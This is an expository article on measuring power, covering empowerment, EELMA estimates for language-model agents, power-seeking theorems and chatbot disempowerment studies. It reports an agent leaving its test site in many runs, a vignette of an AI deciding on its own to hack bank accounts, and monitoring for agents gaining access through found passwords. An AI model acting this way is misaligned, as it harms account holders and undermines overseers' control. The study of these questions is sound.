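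When the coin could appear in any of eight places, the chance of collecting it is 25% in both room A and room B. Two people can therefore disagree about which room gives more control and both be right about the odds. A measurer needs to know which kind of control a person was rating before calling the rating an illusion.

Participants in this experiment knew how the rooms worked, so it did not test whether people can detect a dead dial. But an analyst can calculate the measure twice, first with the believed probabilities and then with the true ones. Suppose the manager thinks the dead dial works like the live one. The believed reachabilities are 0.9 for warm and 0.8 for cold, which add up to 1.7 when ℓ is 1. The true ones are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1. With two settings and two outcomes, the total is always 1 plus the size of the effect, so the manager believes the dead dial has an effect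 of 0.7 when its actual effect is 0.

### Reputation for power

Other people's beliefs about who is powerful are a second kind of perceived control. Sociologists who study a city's leaders can't assign mayors by coin toss, so they sometimes start from these beliefs. Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, compares several methods, including these three:

| Method | What the researcher does | How it can mislead |
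|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Asks well-placed informants who is powerful, then asks the people they name, until no new names come up | The first choice of informants, the wording of questions, press coverage or a leading role on a single issue can inflate a reputation |
| Positional | Checks who holds important posts | Some office-holders have formal authority but no real power |
| Decisional | Traces who started, changed or blocked a decision | Some steps stay hidden, participants exaggerate or play down their roles, and memories fade |

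Domhoff thinks tracing decisions comes closest to measuring power but is the hardest method to use accurately. It can also make a good guesser look powerful. Dahl's "chameleon" senator, for example, always guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. Domhoff recommends combining methods that rely on different kinds of evidence, so that their errors cancel out.

Comparing methods works only if they don't share the same error. In the dead-dial office, colleagues say the manager controls the heating, and the manager's job description includes control of the heating. The records show that the manager asked for warmth and got it on 90% of mornings. All three methods wrongly identify the manager as the person in control.

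Perceptions can also lag behind real power. Domhoff mentions small cults in which the group grows more and more deferential, and the leader only gradually realizes how much power this brings.

### Blaming the AI or the user

Observers also form beliefs about who caused a particular event. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in the UK and US short stories in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how far each had caused the losses, from 0 to 100. One experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself:

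| Version of the story | AI's causal rating | User's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and tells the AI to hack | 62 | 82 |
| User chooses the goal, AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses the goal and decides to hack | 78 | 48 |

The ratings also depended on who was human. In the second version, where a human asked for money and the AI decided to hack, the AI's rating was 80. When the roles were swapped, the human's rating was about 92.

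The ratings also depended on the rest of the system. In another variation of the second version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, even though the user gave the same kind of instruction as before. Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered the user's rating but barely changed the AI's.

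These numbers are evidence of how people judge the user and the AI, not of how much difference either one made. When the user ordered the hacking, participants put the likelihood of the losses at about 24 out of 100 without the user and 22 without the AI. By the participants' own estimates, the user and the AI mattered almost equally, yet their causal ratings were 20 points apart and their blame ratings 39 points apart.

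Carro and Lagnado suggest that people respond to intention and autonomy. That is a poor way to measure power, because an analyst could halve the user's measured power by describing the software as two parts. It may still be a sensible way to assign responsibility, and it could help predict what a jury will decide.

### When belief creates power

One could object to setting perceived power aside, because people often obey someone they think is strong, and their obedience gives that person real power.

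Suppose the manager's colleagues believe that the manager runs the building. They keep the windows shut on 80% of mornings when the manager asks them to, and on 30% when the manager says nothing. The manager's effect on the windows is 0.5, and the room may be warmer as a result, although the dial still has no effect on the boiler. Then the colleagues find out that the dial does nothing. They now keep the windows shut on 35% of mornings when asked, and the effect falls to 0.05.

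The objection is right that the manager had real power over the windows. A measurer should count the colleagues' compliance, which their belief helped cause. If they had held the same belief but ignored every request, the manager's power would have been zero. Anyone reporting the 0.5 should also name the belief as the base of the power, in Dahl's sense, because most of the power disappeared when the belief did.

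### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

This kind of compliance also appears in conversations with AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's wording unchanged.

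Sharma and colleagues define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic, or their actions less consistent with their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Most grades measure *potential* disempowerment. If the AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, the potential for distorting reality is graded severe whether or not the reply changes what the user thinks. *Actualized* distortion requires some sign in the conversation that it happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the AI wrote.

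| Quantity | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations | A risk to the user's perception |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% | Perception: false beliefs the user seems to have adopted |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% | Closest to lost power: actions the user seems to regret |
| Authority projection | Much rarer at the severe level than severe vulnerability, which appeared in about 1 in 300 | Perception: how much authority the user thinks the AI has |
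| Thumbs-up ratings | Above average where disempowerment potential was moderate or severe | Perception: whether the user liked the conversation |

About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations showed actualized action distortion. Even this figure does not directly measure lost power, because nobody knows what those users would have written without the AI. Randomized persuasion studies can provide a baseline for this kind of comparison. The definition also covers only outcomes, not capacity. Someone who lets the AI draft a public comment that misstates their views can still write their own next time. To detect lost capacity, researchers would have to test what people can do unaided, because people can come to rely more on an adviser without noticing.

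Sharma and colleagues think their actualized rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot. Grading errors could instead make reported rates too high. If the AI grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would make up 0.05% of all conversations, about two-thirds of the reported rate for severe reality distortion potential. More than 95% of the AI's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it on every case except the severe ones.

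The differences between topics are easier to trust because they are large. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The thumbs-up ratings come from a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on. Sharma and colleagues suggest these users may have preferred short-term satisfaction to their long-term interests, or genuinely wanted to defer to the AI. We can't tell from their approval whether they kept any power. In the main sample, most users who seemed to have adopted a false belief kept believing it, and some thanked the AI for opening their eyes.

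## Measuring how many different states an agent can bring about

A heating dial has two positions and only one outcome matters, so its effect is the difference between the probabilities of that outcome under each position. A robot that can drive to any of 50 rooms, or a program that can click on anything in a web page, has many actions with many possible results. *Empowerment* is a single number, in bits, that measures the range of states such an agent can reliably bring about.

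### Mutual information and channel capacity

*Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty about something before anyone observes it. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely rooms have 2 bits, and an outcome with a 90% chance has only 0.469 bits. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each possibility by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

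*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. For an agent's action A and the later state S,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state when the action is unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If the actions have no effect on the later state, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero.

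Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any mix of actions can produce. Engineers use it for the most information that a noisy telephone line can carry. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's surroundings as a line of this kind, which carries information from its actions to its sensors:

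Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aₜⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later, and p(a) is the probability of sequence a.

Klyubin and colleagues used sensor readings because they wanted a quantity that an animal or robot could work out for itself. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. This rule works poorly when an outside observer is measuring power, because a manager who sets a room's heating from another city controls its temperature even though they cannot feel it. Measuring the agent's influence on the state itself, rather than on its sensor readings, solves this problem.

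### Worked examples

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a grid and can move up, down, left or right. If it chooses each move a quarter of the time, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about its next cell. Knowing the move removes all of that uncertainty, so the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a later introduction to the subject, shows that whenever the agent's actions fully determine the outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach.

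In a corner of the grid, two of the robot's four moves run into walls and leave it where it is. The four moves then have three possible results, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it chose all four moves equally often, it would stay put half the time, and its moves would carry only 1.5 bits. To reach the maximum, it has to choose the blocked moves less often.

Now suppose a two-way heating switch misfires 10% of the time, whether it is set to "up" for warm or "down" for cold. If a coin toss decides the setting, the room is equally likely to be warm or cold, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the setting reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, so the switch's capacity is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. MIT's *18.310 lecture notes* give the general formula for an error rate of p as 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the uncertainty that remains once the setting is known.

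The table compares several heating controls.

| Control | Chance of warmth, up / down | Effect | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead dial | 90% / 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Very unreliable switch | 55% / 45% | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Live dial | 90% / 20% | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Switch that misfires 10% of the time | 90% / 10% | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| The same switch wired backwards | 10% / 90% | −0.8 | 0.53 |
| Perfect switch | 100% / 0% | 1 | 1 |

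As an effect gets smaller, empowerment in bits shrinks much faster. The very unreliable switch can add ten warm mornings per hundred, which an office might well notice, but its empowerment is less than a hundredth of a bit. Empowerment also does not depend on the direction of an effect. The backwards switch has as much empowerment as the correctly wired one, although a manager who trusts the labels will usually get the wrong temperature.

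The result also depends on how finely the measurer divides up the states. Suppose a thermostat has 16 settings, each of which produces a different temperature. It has 4 bits of empowerment if the measurer records the temperature, but 1 bit if they record only "warm" or "cold". For this reason, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of a system at a stated resolution and time horizon.

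A longer horizon usually raises empowerment. On an open grid, a robot that can move in four directions or stay put can reach five cells in one step, which is 2.32 bits. Over five steps it has 3,125 possible action sequences, but they end in only 61 different cells, which is 5.93 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that empowerment jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something new, such as an object the agent can move, which a one-step measurement would miss.

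### Estimating the probabilities and finding the maximum

As with the dial's effect, the probabilities must come from interventions. For the manager who turned up a dial that had no effect, and did so only on mild mornings, the mutual information calculated from the log would still be 0.11 bits. Salge and colleagues accept observational data only if the analyst can rule out a common cause, such as the weather.

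Once the probabilities are known, the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm* finds the mix of actions that carries the most information. For the robot in the corner, it works as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability. Each move has a probability of 1/4, so the robot stays put with probability 1/2 and enters each neighbouring cell with probability 1/4.
2. Score each action by how distinctive its results are. The score is the average of log₂(probability of the result after this action ÷ overall probability of the result). A move that works scores log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2, and a blocked move scores log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1.
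3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each working move rises to 1/3, and each blocked move falls to 1/6.
4. Repeat until the average score stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

Here the algorithm needs only one round, after which every move scores log₂ 3. Noisy systems take more rounds. For the live dial, the algorithm converges to choosing "up" on about 52% of mornings. An action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, so initially leaving out a possible action can make the result too low.

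### What an agent could do and what its policy does

Empowerment measures capacity. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) compare the calculation to removing whatever controls the agent's behaviour and studying the "empty shell" that remains. An expert and a novice at the same controls therefore have the same empowerment.

To compare the expert with the novice, one can instead calculate the mutual information under each agent's actual policy. This quantity, also called *effective empowerment*, can never exceed the capacity. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "on-policy empowerment", and *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses "action empowerment" for the information carried by the actions an agent actually took. A report of "empowerment" may contain either this quantity or the capacity, so it helps to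 check which.

Effective empowerment differs from exercised influence, though the two are easy to confuse. An example with three managers who have the same live dial shows the difference. In this example, the baseline for exercised influence is "dial down".

| Manager's policy | Exercised influence | Effective empowerment (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 |
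| Up on 90% of mornings, at random | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Coin toss | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The manager who always turns the dial up warms the room most often but scores zero, because anyone who knows this manager's policy already knows the action and learns nothing new about the room from seeing it. The same is true of any agent that always takes the same action in a given state. A dam operator who opens the floodgates whenever the reservoir is full and one who never touches the gates both score zero, no matter how many villages are downstream.

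Purposeful agents often behave this way, because once they have found the best action they have little reason to try another. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an agent with a fixed goal and no randomness in its policy generates no information of this kind. Its actions carry information only if its goal varies and the observer does not know which goal it has. With four equally likely goals, its actions can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

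Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 simple situations with eight actions and five possible goals. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, and agents that always chose the best action for their goal used 0.497 bits of it. Effective empowerment can therefore come close to capacity when goals vary enough, but it may be near zero if a tester gives a skilled agent the same task every time.

### EELMA: estimating empowerment from text

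Agents built on language models act and observe in text, and the same state can appear in many different wordings. An analyst who counts how often each action leads to each text would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, propose a method called EELMA to get around this. It estimates effective empowerment in five steps:

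1. Run the agent on many tasks. Record what it observed, what it did, and what it observed a random number of steps later.
2. Convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers produced by a language model. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers.
3. Train a network to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains later observations from other runs. The network sees only the embedding of the current observation. This is a *contrastive* method, and the resulting score estimates how much more likely the later observation is than usual.
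4. Train a second score in the same way, but include the agent's action.
5. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the differences over all the records.

Suppose a page appears later in 25% of cases overall, but in 50% of cases after the agent clicks a particular link. The difference for that click is log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1 bit. Because the later observation can be many steps away, it tends to depend less on the first action if the agent acts at random afterwards. This partly offsets the advantage that random behaviour has when the measure covers only a single step.

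EELMA's estimate can be too high or too low, and it sometimes falls below zero, which true mutual information cannot do. Song and colleagues checked it on two puzzles where they could also calculate the true values. In one, the agent moved around a small grid with boxes in the way. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, where it moved discs between three rods without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings of the states are identical.

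EELMA's estimates can be inaccurate even when they have a high rank correlation with the true values. When another language model reworded the observations, EELMA's average estimate was 0.155 bits for the grid, where the true value was 0.134, and 0.025 bits for the Tower of Hanoi, where the true value was 0.295. Anyone using EELMA on a new system should therefore test it first on a small version where they can calculate the true values.

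### What EELMA found

The models in these tests, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, date mainly from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging what current agents can do.

Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the agents' performance and reduced their effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The paper reports the reductions in empowerment as 99% and 65%, but the figures in bits give about 95% and 69%, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. Letting an agent see its previous three steps raised its effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

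Song and colleagues then used *WebArena*, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They compared effective empowerment with a performance score that gives less credit for slower successes. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94 for a code-hosting site, a copy of Reddit and the administration pages of a shop. They found no clear relationship for ordinary shopping, possibly because the agents could reach the right pages but made mistakes when reasoning about prices.

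Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. This was still better than five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, which ranged from −0.38 to 0.16. Only four models took part, so a few unusual results could change these figures considerably. The ranking also looks different when the measure of performance is the share of tasks completed, as three of the models' results on the Reddit copy show:

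| Model | Tasks completed | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17% | 0.39 |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest effective empowerment. It also took more steps per success than GPT-4o, which lowered its performance score. Effective empowerment would therefore be a poor guide for a buyer who only cares whether an agent eventually finishes the job.

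*τ-bench* tests agents on customer service, where they use software tools to look up and change bookings or orders. On airline tasks, the effective empowerment of three Qwen2.5 models increased with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did their performance. On retail tasks, smaller models had higher effective empowerment even though they performed worse.

The clearest result for monitoring power comes from a version of the shop administration site that required a login. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them, and the tests gave no reward for logging in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. A correct password opens pages the agent could not otherwise reach, so an observer who knows the agent typed it can predict much better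 what the agent will see next.

Most of the clear evidence came from passwords. Valid passwords averaged 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112, a statistically significant difference. Usernames showed a similar gap, but there were only 22 invalid username entries, too few to rule out chance. The result suggests that EELMA could flag when an agent gains access, even if no one has listed in advance which actions to look for. It is less certain that EELMA would work as an alarm, because that also depends on how often harmless actions score equally high.

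### High scores for the wrong reasons

The reversed retail results came from error messages. All three models had pass rates of only 3% to 7%, and the smaller ones made up many different invalid tool requests. Each kind of invalid request produced its own error message, so the action predicted the later text well and EELMA gave it a high score, even though the customer's order had not changed. A score that rises as the pass rate falls is a warning sign, especially if many of the later observations are errors. To check, the analyst can treat all error messages as one state and rerun the estimate. If the score drops sharply, most of it came from the variety of the errors.

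Off-task browsing also raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the Reddit tasks. The model left the test site in 43 of 106 runs, most often for the real Reddit. It performed poorly but still had about as much effective empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. A sign of this problem is a high score from an agent that completes few tasks and visits many addresses outside the test site.

Song and colleagues say that these visits inflated the estimate. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure skill at the task. Someone measuring an agent's reach might still count the visits, because an agent that can leave its test environment has options the designers did not intend. Evaluators should report the score both with and without the outside pages.

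The opposite error, making a powerful agent look weak, can occur when the agent acts by influencing what other agents believe. Suppose an agent persuades a manager on Monday to approve a payment on Friday. If the log covers only the agent's own screen and stops on Monday, the only recorded result is a sent message. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not capture such indirect influence. One warning sign is that an agent sends many messages to people or other agents, but the recorded states include none of their later decisions. Adding those decisions to the state and recording for longer would capture some of the missing influence.

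Capacity, even when estimated perfectly, can be high for an agent that cannot get anything it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant gives the person seven switches unrelated to the goals and blocks every route to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and opens the routes. The person can then reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

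An assistant designed to maximize the person's empowerment would choose the useless board, and in other settings it might also reduce a bystander's empowerment. More switches or more steps would make the board's advantage larger. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's alternative measure would give the board no credit, because it is based on how likely a person would be to achieve each goal they might have.

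## Measuring how well an agent can reach different goals

Empowerment is measured without reference to goals, so a person's ability to flip seven switches counts as power even if the switches affect nothing they want. Other measures use a list of things an agent might want and rate how well it could achieve each one. Researchers mostly disagree about how to combine these ratings into one number. The simplest method leaves them separate.

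### Comparing what two positions make possible

Suppose two office managers have different heating dials. The first can make the chance of a warm room anything from 20% to 90%, by choosing a setting or by tossing a weighted coin to choose one. The second can make it anything from 10% to 90% in the same way. The second manager can produce any probability the first can, and so has at least as much power, whatever either of them wants.

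Tarsney defines this comparison for an agent facing a series of choices and chance events. A *lottery* is a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. If L(t) is the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from position t by following some policy, then

t₁ gives at least as much power as t₂ if L(t₁) contains L(t₂)

and strictly more power if L(t₁) also contains other lotteries. An agent can never do worse at its goal by having the larger set. If the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger one, with room on every side, any agent that cares about the outcome does better. A perfect switch, with a range of 0% to 100%, has this advantage over the 10%-to-90% dial. The 10%-to-90% dial improves on the 20%-to-90% dial only for people who want the room cold.

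This comparison can rank some important pairs. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing, so survival gives at least as much power as death. Free information never reduces power either, because the agent can ignore it. But Tarsney points out that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other.

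Oberman makes a similar comparison for agents that act over a long period. Oberman records each possible future as how much time the agent spends in each state and what it does there, with later time counting for less. One position is at least as powerful as another if its set of possible records contains the other's. This is true exactly when the agent can get at least as much value from the first position under every possible goal. An analyst comparing two starting states should leave the first moment out of the record, because futures that start in different states can't match exactly.

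Oberman gives the example of a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one, whom this method cannot rank because each can do things the other cannot. A numerical measure has to compare them, which requires an extra assumption. Any measure that never falls when the set of futures grows will respect the ranking where one exists, so such measures can disagree only about the unranked pairs.

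Tarsney also tries a looser comparison in which the analyst may relabel the outcomes. Suppose one dial can set the chance of a warm room anywhere from 10% to 60%, and another from 20% to 90%. The first range does not fit inside the second, but swapping "warm" and "cold" for the first dial changes its range to 40% to 90%, which does fit. The second dial then counts as more powerful, but the ranking no longer holds for every goal, since someone who wants a cold room would prefer the first.

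Some pairs of positions remain unranked even after relabelling. One of Tarsney's proofs uses two positions that work like a draw from a hat. Suppose an office chooses where to have lunch by drawing one of four slips of paper, each naming a different restaurant. Vera can remove one slip, which leaves each of the other restaurants with a chance of 1/3. Sam can instead add two slips for one restaurant, which raises its chance to 3/6 and leaves each of the others with 1/6.

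Whether Vera or Sam has more power over lunch depends on their preferences. If each hates one restaurant and likes the other three equally, Vera is certain to be satisfied and Sam has a 5/6 chance. If each likes only one restaurant, Vera's chance is 1/3 and Sam's is 1/2. Relabelling the restaurants does not settle who has more power, because Vera and Sam can already apply their power to any of the four.

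### POWER: averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a measure that can rank any two positions. They represent a goal as a *reward function* R, which gives every state a number for how good it is. The value V(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from state s onwards, including the reward for s itself. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the reward one step ahead to γ times its size, two steps ahead to γ² times, and so on. Then

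POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The discounted sum would grow without limit as γ approached 1, so the factor at the front turns it into an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A robot that is permanently off stays in one state, so its POWER is the average of one such number, or 1/2. A robot that can move to either of two spots and stay there can choose the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two such numbers, or 2/3. If it can visit one of the spots but must leave after a single step, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

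In the restaurant example, if the choice of restaurant is permanent, POWER is simply the average expected reward from using the slips as well as possible. The ranking then depends on the goals in the average:

| Goals included in the average | Vera's POWER | Sam's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| One restaurant worth 0, the other three worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One restaurant worth 1, the other three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
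| Each restaurant worth an independent random number from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With independent random numbers, the four rewards average 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, from smallest to largest. Vera removes the worst restaurant and gets an average of (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. Sam backs the best and gets an average of 0.8/2 + (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/6 = 0.6. Vera and Sam have equal power only because of this distribution of goals.

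### Does the assumed distribution do the work?

After a talk in 2020, Oliver Habryka pointed out to Turner that averaging over goals requires deciding how much weight to give each one. If most of the weight goes to strange goals that favour being unable to act, being switched off will look powerful. Turner replied that in a system with finitely many states, an analyst can use the distribution that assumes the least about the goals, and that this recovers the normal idea of power.

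The lunch example shows the limits of this reply. All three distributions treat the four restaurants alike, so not knowing which ones a person likes gives no reason to choose one distribution over another. That choice depends on whether people are easy or hard to please. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking can reliably predict which position an agent with unknown goals will choose, unless the analyst knows more about where those goals come from.

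Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution, and they offer another reply. They take any reward function, list every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many versions favour each position. For example, suppose one robot is off and another can stay in either of two rooms, and these three states have different rewards. Being off is better only if it has the highest reward, which happens in 2 of the 6 arrangements. The robot with two rooms does better in the other 4, whatever the three rewards are. More generally, at least as many versions favour one position as another if its possible futures include a relabelled copy of the other's.

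The count gives every reshuffled version equal weight, although Turner and colleagues accept that some may be more likely than others in practice. It also can't rank Vera and Sam, because Vera does better on every reshuffle of the easy-to-please goal and Sam does better on every reshuffle of the hard-to-please one.

Thorstad set out five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In the 2026 paper introduced earlier, Thorstad argues that we learn little about what a person will do by reshuffling their values. A man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder as options makes crime the best choice in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of the values, up from 1 of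 2, but he is no more likely to be a criminal.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example poses a more direct problem for measurement. Instead of switching off, an AI system enters a closed network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If it can move freely among 99 of these states, and their rewards are independent random numbers, its POWER is 99/100. That is higher than the POWER of a robot choosing between two useful rooms, although Dreamland has no effect on the outside world. An analyst could object that the 99 states are practically the same and deserve similar rewards. Thorstad sympathizes with this objection but notes that accepting it means abandoning the method of counting arrangements.

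These objections are stronger against predictions than against measurements. If an analyst uses POWER to predict what an unknown AI system will want, an arbitrary distribution of goals can produce an arbitrary prediction. But a company that wants to know how useful a building's controls are can ask the tenants what temperatures they want and use their answers as the distribution. The result fairly measures how well the controls can meet those tenants' needs. Without such evidence, the analyst should try several distributions and report whether the ranking changes.

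POWER can also be misleadingly high because it assumes the best possible policy. In Turner's example from the talk, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone. The victim's POWER might still be high because some bizarre sequence of twitches might incapacitate anyone watching, and a perfect policy would use it. Turner preferred to ask how well an algorithm with realistic abilities could achieve each goal in that situation, but he had no precise way to decide which plans such an algorithm could find.

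### Heitzig and Potham's measure of a person's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) introduces a measure that accounts for people's mistakes and limited knowledge. Heitzig and Potham revised it in August 2026. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces several choices made for convenience with formal requirements, or *axioms*.

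A goal in this measure is a set of states that a person might want to reach, such as "the room is warm". The measure needs a model of how the person would behave with each goal, but it does not need to know which goal they actually have. It first calculates their capability C for each goal:

- C = 1 if the goal is already met.
- C = 0 if the process ends without meeting it.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the expected value of C at the next step.

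C is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.9 and someone is certain to reach a goal in three steps, C is 0.9³ = 0.73. The person's power in bits combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. The axioms determine most of this formula:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| All goals count alike, more capability at any goal means more power, goals with equal capability in two positions do not affect the comparison, and unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum with one term for each goal |
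| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Each term rises faster and faster as C increases |
| Delaying every goal equally never changes which position has more power | Each term is C to a fixed power; together with the preference for reliability, that power must be above 1 |
| A person's powers over two unrelated situations add up | The formula takes a logarithm of the sum |

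For example, someone who can choose between two temperatures and, separately, among four lighting colours has 1 + 2 = 3 bits, because there are eight combinations. The axioms for C allow more than one formula, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest. In 2025 they had called their choice of logarithm "somewhat arbitrary".

The preference for reliability has a large effect, as the two-button rooms from the discussion of perceived control show. If each place a button can lead to counts as a goal, room A offers two goals the agent can reach with certainty, and room B offers four it can reach with 50% probability each.

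| Exponent ζ | Two certain goals | Four goals at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit | log₂(4 × 0.5) = 1 bit |
| 2 | log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit | log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits |

With an exponent of 2, a person in room B has no power. That may be too harsh, because they can still rule out two of the four places, and many people would call that some power.

Heitzig and Potham's main argument for an exponent of 2 is symmetry. Someone who can choose any of four outcomes for certain has 2 bits of power. If chance alone picks one of the four with equal probability, an exponent of 2 gives −2 bits, which they interpret as all the power belonging to nature. This symmetry is a convention, and an analyst who doesn't need it could use 1.5 or report results for several exponents.

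The measure has no probability distribution over goals, but the list of goals has a similar effect because every goal on it counts equally. Vera and Sam show how much this matters with an exponent of 2:

- If the goals are "go to restaurant 1", "go to restaurant 2" and so on, Vera has −1.17 bits and Sam has 0.
- If the goals are "avoid restaurant 1", "avoid restaurant 2" and so on, Vera has 2 bits and Sam has 1.47.

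Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the result, for instance by including many variations of one goal. For some cases, they suggest treating each state as its own goal. This removes the need to write a list, but in the restaurant example it assumes that only one specific outcome would satisfy each person.

Modelling mistakes also means that extra options can reduce power. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With 19 options, they get what they want 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they succeed only 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits. POWER and empowerment would both be higher for the longer menu.

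### Adding up several people's power

A simple total would treat two people with 3 bits each the same as one with 5 bits and one with 1. Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to favour the equal split, and they combine individual powers as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. With ξ set to 1, the two groups compare as follows:

- 3 and 3 bits: P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/8) = 2 bits.
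- 5 and 1 bits: P = −log₂(1/32 + 1/2) = about 0.91 bits.

This formula also follows from axioms. One requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the result, as long as their order stays the same. Another requires that adding someone with unlimited power doesn't change the result, so the presence of very powerful people doesn't hide everyone else's weakness.

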